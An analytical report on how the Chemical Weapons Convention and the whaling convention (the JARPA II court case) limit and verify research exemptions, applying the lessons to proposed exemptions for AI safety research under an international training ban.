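The rules are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A country may never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. It also may not acquire more than one tonne in any year, counting production, imports and chemicals taken from old weapons stocks. Within those limits, it may have only as much as it can justify for the permitted purposes.

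| Where a country may make Schedule 1 chemicals | Purposes | Yearly limit | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its single small-scale facility | All four | Within the national tonne | Yes |
| One other site for protective work | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Any number of other approved sites | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

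The treaty also limits equipment. The reaction vessels at the single small-scale facility must not be set up to run continuously, and none may hold more than 100 litres. The combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. An inspector can check these volumes by measuring the vessels, without relying on what the staff say about their plans.

Even the permitted quantities could kill many people. About 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so 100 grams contains 10,000 lethal doses. The limits are meant to keep permitted stocks far smaller than an arsenal. Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons between them. A government that lied about why it wanted a tonne of sarin could still attack a city with it, but could not supply an army for long.

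Governments approve individual projects, rather than the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They must tell the OPCW about a new facility at least 180 days before it starts work, and send a forecast before each year begins and a report after it ends. A country may transfer a chemical only to another member state, which may not pass it on, and both countries must notify the OPCW 30 days ahead. For medical transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in diagnostic tests, they need only notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer.

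Part VI gives the OPCW no power to revoke a laboratory's permission, so revocation depends on national law. Britain requires a licence to make, possess or use these chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Under an Australian law, permits can carry conditions and be revoked (Australian Government, 1994). In 2021 the member states suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW because it had used chemical weapons, but not its right to do permitted research.

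### Eight batches or nine

Suppose a cancer laboratory makes eight 12-gram batches of nitrogen mustard a year, for a total of 96 grams. It may need a licence from its own government, but it has no duties to the OPCW and gets no international inspections.

A ninth batch would bring the total to 108 grams, above the 100-gram limit. The government would have to approve the site and declare it to the OPCW 180 days in advance. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, American laboratories must file 200 days ahead, which gives officials time to pass the declaration on. The government and the OPCW would also have to agree on inspection procedures before production passed the limit. After that, inspectors could arrive with as little as 24 hours' notice, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. They would check that the laboratory made only the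 chemical it had declared, that the amount matched its needs, and that none had gone elsewhere.

A laboratory that wanted to make a ninth batch in November could stay under the 100-gram limit by waiting until January, when the annual count restarts. The limit also applies to each facility separately, so a company with three laboratories could make 96 grams in each, or 288 grams in total, without declaring any of it. MIRI's draft treaty has the same weakness for training runs just under 10²² FLOP. The weakness matters less under the Convention because all 288 grams still count towards the national limit of one tonne.

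If the laboratory made 12 grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, the 100-gram allowance would not apply. Protective work must take place at the single small-scale facility or at the one other site approved for it, presumably because such work is the closest of the four purposes to military research. Applying the treaty therefore still requires judging purpose. An antidote for soldiers is both medical and protective, and Part VI has no rule for choosing between the two.

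Inspectors also check purpose least strictly where the quantities are largest. At the smaller declared sites, they must verify that the amounts are consistent with the stated need. At the single small-scale facility, Part VI requires them to verify only that the declared amounts are correct and do not exceed a tonne.

### What the inspections found

OPCW (2025) reported 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries at the end of 2024. Inspectors visited 11 of them that year, or 39%, compared with 3% of ordinary chemical plants. Visits averaged 21 inspector-days at Schedule 1 facilities and about eight at ordinary plants. Inspectors can supervise Schedule 1 facilities this closely because there are so few of them.

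The inspections have found little wrong. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) counts 303 Schedule 1 inspections since 1997. Of the 11 in 2018, one raised an issue that needed further attention. Countries also seem to use far less than they are allowed. In 2017, transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals worldwide totalled 0.3 grams. Countries that destroyed their weapons stockpiles together kept 2.9 tonnes of agent for permitted purposes, or about 41 grams for every tonne they had declared of the most dangerous class of weapons.

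Reporting by both sides works well for such a small trade. The sender and recipient both declared 28 of the 29 Schedule 1 transfers made in 2023, and only the recipient declared the other. Among larger transfers of less dangerous chemicals, the two countries' figures disagreed in 567 of 807 cases. However, three of the 24 countries that declared Schedule 1 production plans for 2026 missed the deadline, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

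The worst violations have happened outside the declared facilities. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared a weapons programme for destruction. It then amended its declaration 20 times as inspectors found gaps. The amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, and work on six chemical warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues inspectors had raised were still unresolved. Inspectors also detected a controlled chemical at a research centre in Barzah in 2018 and were still waiting for an explanation six years later.

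President Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor has been more open. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared. Inspectors could have measured Syria's permitted chemicals correctly and still missed those bombs.

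### Protective research under suspicion

In March 2018 somebody poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it and suggested that the poison might have come from a laboratory in Britain, the Czech Republic, Slovakia or Sweden. Salisbury is a few miles from Porton Down, the defence laboratory that houses Britain's single small-scale facility, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The Czech president then said that a military institute in his country had made and tested a small amount of a related agent the year before.

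Protective research made Russia's claim harder to dismiss, because testing a detector for Novichok requires a sample of it. Even accurate records of quantities would not have settled the argument. The one-tonne limit is designed to prevent war, but an assassin needs only milligrams, which could fall within the measurement error of an ordinary production run.

Before 2019, Novichok agents were not on Schedule 1, so laboratories could make them without counting them towards any of the limits. That year, the member states added three families of chemicals and one single chemical, including Novichok agents. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes that this was the first change to the treaty's lists since 1997. Using Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose, listed or not. The gap affected only declarations, limits and inspections.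 An AI treaty could also ban dangerous training in general terms and use lists only to decide what laboratories must report, but it would have to update the lists much more often than every 22 years.

The Novichok poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 led 55 member states to issue a joint statement at the OPCW's conference the next year, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Russia is not among the 24 countries that declared Schedule 1 production plans for 2026. If a Russian laboratory made the poison, routine inspections of declared Schedule 1 facilities would not cover that laboratory.

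The treaty has a remedy for this, the challenge inspection, which lets one member demand short-notice access to any site in another member's territory. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that none has ever taken place. A country that asks for one makes a serious public accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused country looks innocent. That could happen even when the accusation is true, because a few grams of agent are easy to move before inspectors arrive.

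*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspections of data centres, including short-notice visits for suspected violations, like the OPCW's challenge inspections. These visits would help only if countries used them. A treaty could give each member a fixed number of challenge inspections a year, or choose some sites at random, so that a visit would not require an accusation.

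### Grams and FLOP

A national allowance for AI safety research would spare a council from voting on each project. It would also be fairer than the MAGIC proposal, since every country could have its own small facility. But an allowance would be difficult to apply to computation, which behaves very differently from a chemical.

The one-tonne limit has never needed adjusting because a gram of sarin is as toxic today as it was in 1997. A fixed ceiling on computation loosens as algorithms improve, since the same amount of computation then produces a more capable model. Computation is also a rougher guide to danger than the quantity of a chemical. Even *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), which defends computation thresholds, allows for "occasional surprising leaps" in performance. After a model is built, a laboratory can give it new abilities with more training, whereas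 nobody can make stored sarin much more toxic.

Ten 100-kilogram drums of sarin contain as much poison as a one-tonne tank, but a fixed amount of computation can produce a much more capable model if it all goes into one. Suppose a treaty allowed each country 10²⁵ FLOP a year for safety research. One country might train ten models with 10²⁴ FLOP each, while another used its whole allowance on a single model, about half the computation used to train GPT-4. If the second country continued training that model the next year, it would reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's level, without exceeding its annual allowance. A computation quota would therefore need a second limit on how much computation can go into any one model, counted from the start of its training.

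Copying is a more serious problem. Ten laboratories can each have a full copy of the same model, whereas a tonne of chemical agent divided among them gives each only 100 kilograms. The OPCW can compare two countries' accounts because any agent that leaves a laboratory is missing from its stock. A laboratory that gives away a copy of a model still has the model, so its accounts don't change.

Destruction is also easier to verify for chemicals than for AI models. Inspectors watched countries destroy their declared stockpiles, and chemical work often leaves traces that sampling can detect, as at Barzah. A deleted model leaves no residue in the building, and a copy kept on a disk works as well as the original.

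Knowledge survives the destruction of both chemical weapons and AI models. Chemists who have made VX still know how, but they would need controlled ingredients and specialised equipment to make it again. Anyone with a copied model needs only enough chips to run it, which for a small model may mean a single computer. *Double-edged tech*, from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that weapons treaties came to rely on controlling physical items because weapons depended on them. For AI, chips are the obvious equivalent. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that efforts to detect misuse have focused on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. It also predicts that hardware controls will be insufficient, partly because of better algorithms, fine-tuning and freely available models.

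A low limit restricts chemical research very little, but it may prevent the most important AI safety experiments. Researchers can test a gas mask with a gram of nerve agent, and the result holds however many tonnes an enemy has, whereas tests on a small AI model may not show whether an alignment method works on a large one.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that agreements can be worthwhile even if they only partly succeed, and notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention has exceptions and violators. Partial success is a fair standard for a weapon whose harm grows with the amount used, but it is less reassuring if a single hidden AI model could cause a catastrophe.

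The limit on reaction vessels may be the part most worth copying. At the rate in MIRI's draft treaty, 32 H100 chips take about a year to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator could hold an exempt laboratory to that amount by allowing it 32 chips and no access to others. Inspectors could count the chips, and the laboratory could not exceed its yearly quantity even if it mislabeled its projects. However, repeating the data-filtering experiment with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take the laboratory three years, and it could also use the chips to run any stronger model brought in from outside.

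## Scientific whaling: a court decides what counts as research

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits how much nerve agent a country may make for research, but the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) lets each government decide how many whales its own scientists may kill. Fifteen governments signed the whaling treaty in Washington, and Japan joined in 1951. After the members banned commercial whaling in the 1980s, Japan killed more than 10,000 whales in the Antarctic under research permits.

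Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between countries. In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, its judgment of 31 March 2014, the court found that the permits for Japan's second Antarctic whaling programme were not for research. The judges reached this finding without ruling on Japanese officials' private motives.

### Permits that a country gives its own scientists

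Article VIII of the convention lets a government permit its nationals to "kill, take and treat whales for purposes of scientific research". The government sets whatever catch limits and other conditions it "thinks fit", and the convention's other rules do not apply to this whaling. The government must report each permit to the International Whaling Commission, on which every member country has a seat, and may revoke the permit at any time. The article also requires permit holders to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so they may sell the meat.

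Since 1979, governments have had to show proposed permits to the Commission's Scientific Committee before issuing them. The committee can comment on a permit but can't refuse it, and when its members disagree it generally avoids adopting the majority's view. In practice, a country could claim the exemption for itself, much as a developer can under the EU AI Act.

In 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero. Japan objected, which freed it from the ban, but withdrew its objection in 1986. The ban began to bind Japan after the 1986–87 season, and the next season Japan started a research programme called JARPA. Japan said that supporters of the ban had justified it by a lack of data, so it made sense to collect some. Australia quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the government wanted "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another", though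 Japan could have had both motives.

JARPA lasted 18 years and killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales. In November 2005, a year before the Scientific Committee held its final review of JARPA, Japan began a second programme, JARPA II, with much higher catch targets. Sixty-three of the committee's participants declined to assess the new plan until they had finished reviewing the old programme.

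### What JARPA II planned and what it did

JARPA II had four aims: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, track the boundaries between whale stocks, and improve how the Commission manages minke whales. The work on competition drew on a theory about krill, the small crustaceans that these whales eat. Hunters had killed so many large whales that minke whales may have had more krill to eat, and minke whales may go hungry as the large species recover. Japan therefore planned to kill whales of three species.

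| Species | Yearly target, end of JARPA | Yearly target, JARPA II | Actual catch in JARPA II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 400 | 850 | 853 in the first season; about 450 a year on average; 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | None | 50 | 18 in seven seasons |
| Humpback | None | 50 | None |

By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's objectives. It had also given three conference presentations and sent the Scientific Committee eight papers, six of which were reports on the voyages.

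### The court's test

The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, meaning that the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

The first question, whether the whaling programme involved scientific research, was easy because scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data. The judges declined to define scientific research. An expert called by Australia had proposed a definition that required peer review and allowed killing whales only when no other method would work, but the judges thought it described good research rather than all research.

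The court decided the case on the second question. The judges said they did not need to assess whether Japan's objectives were important or its methods the best available. Officials' motives didn't settle the matter either, since a government may want to gain scientific knowledge and also to protect jobs. But those other goals could not justify killing more whales than was reasonable for the research. Likewise, Japan could sell the meat to pay for research, but it could not kill extra whales to raise funds.

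The court also held that the ban covers all whaling outside Article VIII, except subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples. Australia therefore didn't have to prove that JARPA II was a business. A commentary from Lancaster University (2014) notes that the court avoided calling it commercial whaling. The same rule is useful for any exemption, because the regulator only has to show that a project fails the test for research, not what its real purpose was.

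### The evidence that counted

Most of the argument was about the 850 minke whales. Japan's scientists had calculated how many they would have to examine each year to notice a steady change in, for example, the share of adult females that were pregnant. For a study that examines *n* whales a year for *T* years and looks for a yearly change of *δ*, the number needed is roughly proportional to

1 ÷ (*δ*² × *T*³).

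Looking for a change half as large requires about four times as many whales a year. Doubling the length of the study cuts the yearly number to about an eighth, because there is more data and the change has longer to build up. Japan's own figures, which assume that 90% of adult females are pregnant at the start, roughly follow this pattern:

| Yearly fall to detect | Whales a year, six-year study | Whales a year, twelve-year study |
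|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |

Japan chose six years and a fall of between 1% and 1.5%. To detect a fall of 1.5% a year, a six-year study would kill 3,978 whales and a twelve-year study 1,044, though the longer study would take six more years to give an answer. Nobody disputed these figures. The court objected that the research plan barely explained such choices, which kept producing totals of around 850, but it did not say that Japan should have chosen twelve years. The pattern supported Australia's suspicion that Japan had started with 850 and worked backwards. At the hearings, Japan said the six-year period matched the programme's own reviews, then withdrew that explanation and gave another. Japan's own expert called the period "arbitrary".

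The plan for the larger species was worse. Japan calculated that researchers needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to measure one important trend, but the plan allowed 50 of each. Most of the fin whales lived north of the research area, and the main ship could not haul the bigger fin whales aboard. Japan had justified the high minke target by the need to compare species, so these faults undermined that target too.

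Japan had also neglected non-lethal methods. Both sides agreed that nobody can examine a whale's stomach contents without killing it, so the court accepted that some killing was reasonable. But when a judge asked how Japan had studied the alternatives before setting its targets, Japan produced a one-page summary of a committee disagreement from 1997 and an unpublished paper from 2007. Neither was about JARPA II. The 2007 paper described killing whales as "more desirable" because it could recover the cost of the research.

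The gap between the planned and actual catch was probably the most damaging evidence. Some of the gap had innocent explanations: a fire on the main ship, sabotage by anti-whaling activists, and a request from the Commission's chair to spare humpbacks. But Japan never revised its objectives or targets. It told the court that smaller catches could still give useful results, which made it harder to believe that the research had ever needed 850 whales a year.

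The court discussed three other weaknesses more briefly. JARPA II had no end date, though a timetable with interim targets would have suited research better. It involved little cooperation with other institutions, and it had produced very few publications. The lack of publications is a weaker criticism than it looks, because the main results were not expected until after six years for minke whales and twelve for the other species, but the first six-year phase was already over.

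### Who had to explain what

The court said it would look to Japan, which had granted the permits, to explain the objective basis for granting them. It concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that the programme was reasonable. Any doubt left by gaps in Japan's explanation counted against Japan.

Four of the sixteen judges dissented, and two of them, Owada and Abraham, objected that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014), Owada argued that a court must presume a government's good faith, and that only "hard conclusive evidence" could overturn the presumption. He thought Australia should have had to show that the research was unreasonable. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (2014), he also disagreed with the majority about the basic character of the convention. Owada was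 Japanese, but the other three dissenters came from France, Morocco and Somalia.

In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham* (2014), Abraham objected to an "unfavourable presumption against Japan". He thought the court had only raised doubts, and that nobody can decide what a programme is "for" without looking at its aims. In *Whaling in the Antarctic (Diss. Op. Yusuf)* (2014), Yusuf objected that the court's test appears nowhere in the convention. He saw no clear evidence of commercial whaling in disguise, and noted that the Scientific Committee had found some of the programme's data useful. Bennouna thought the court had taken over work that belonged to the Commission and its Scientific Committee, and that it could not condemn the programme without showing that it was commercial.

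The disagreement over the burden of proof depends partly on whether Article VIII is an exception to a ban. If it is, it seems natural that the country relying on it should show that it applies. Owada denied that it was merely an exception. In his view, a government that issued research permits was doing a job the convention gave it, collecting data that everyone needed to manage whales. The words "thinks fit" support him, at least on the number of whales. The majority replied that whether a project is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

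It was also practical to make Japan explain, because only Japan knew why it had chosen 850 minke whales, and Australia could hardly have proved that there was no good reason. But *Owada and the whale* (2015), a post on the academic law blog Völkerrechtsblog, criticises the court for never saying openly that it was shifting the burden of proof. The court could have required Japan to give its reasons and then required Australia to show that they were inadequate. Japan might well have lost anyway, because the figure of 131 whales came from its own calculations and its own expert criticised the plan for fin whales. The case would have been much closer if it had concerned only the minke target.

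### Revocation, a new programme and withdrawal

The court voted twelve to four to order Japan to revoke all permits for JARPA II and grant no more under it. Judge Xue agreed that the permits fell outside Article VIII, but would have preferred to let Japan correct the faults during a Scientific Committee review due later that year. The court refused to order Japan to issue permits only for research, because the convention already requires this, but it expected Japan to consider the judgment before granting new permits.

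Japan obeyed, and its ships killed no whales in the next Antarctic season. But the order covered only JARPA II, so Japan designed a new programme that would kill 333 minke whales a year for twelve years and no fin or humpback whales. These changes addressed several of the court's criticisms. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, a panel of experts convened by the Commission found in 2015 that Japan had not justified the new plan, but neither the panel nor the Commission could cancel Japan's permits, so the only legal remedy was another lawsuit.

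In October 2015 Japan excluded disputes about living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. That closed off the obvious route to a second case. The fleet sailed in December and caught all 333 whales, more than three times as many as JARPA II had caught in 2012–13.

Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the convention, a few months after the Commission rejected its proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. A member that gives notice by 1 January can leave on 30 June of the same year. Japan left on that date in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, but stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

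The judgment does not explain Japan's departure by itself, since Japan left five years later, after a failed negotiation. But a loose exemption had let Japan keep whaling while it stayed in the treaty, and the judgment made that harder to defend. Strict limits on an exemption can therefore lead countries to leave a treaty. Japan's departure was not all bad for whales, because the Antarctic hunt ended. A country that left a treaty on AI training could keep every model it had trained under an exemption and start training larger ones. Six months' notice would give it more than enough time to prepare. An AI treaty should settle what happens to exempt models before a departure takes effect, for example by having an international body hold part of each model's encryption key.

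### Asking the same of an AI project

Suppose a training ban exempts alignment research, and a laboratory gets permission to train two models with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. It plans to remove text about weapons from one model's training data but not the other's, to test whether filtering works at that scale. The laboratory trains the unfiltered model first, and it turns out to write excellent code. The staff start using it and keep postponing the filtered one.

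Nobody could easily prove that the laboratory had wanted a coding model all along. Under the court's test, nobody would need to, because one model without the other cannot answer the question. The missing model is like the missing humpbacks, and it would show up in the training records. An inspector could put four questions to the laboratory:

- **Why this size?** The plan should give the effect the researchers want to detect, the calculation behind the number and size of the runs, and the cheaper options they rejected. Otherwise, a laboratory that wants more runs can simply choose a smaller effect to look for.
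- **Why not a smaller model?** The court did not require Japan to use lethal methods only as a last resort, but it did expect Japan to have studied the alternatives. For AI the stricter rule makes more sense. Australia never claimed that JARPA II's targets would harm whale stocks, while a single dangerous model could do enormous damage.
- **What has it published?** Some findings are too dangerous to publish, so confidential reports to the regulator should count. They should have to address the question in the plan, since a list of completed training runs is no more a scientific result than a report on a voyage.
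- **When does it end?** The permission should have interim targets and an end date. If the project departs from its plan, as JARPA II did in every season after its first, the laboratory should have to revise the plan or lose the permission.

The court's rule on whale meat can also apply to AI training. A laboratory could sell access to an exempt model to pay for its research, if the ban allowed such sales, but it could not train a larger model in order to earn more from customers.

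A regulator would have to ask these questions before training and again at each interim target. Australia's case took almost four years, and JARPA II ran for nine seasons before the court stopped it. Japan's new programme also shows that a determined applicant can learn to write a better plan, so someone with the power to reject the plan has to review it.

Even then, the test would catch false claims of research but not real safety research that also makes AI more capable. The first experiments on learning from human feedback, a method later used to train ChatGPT, would have passed easily because they were small and had a clear safety question.
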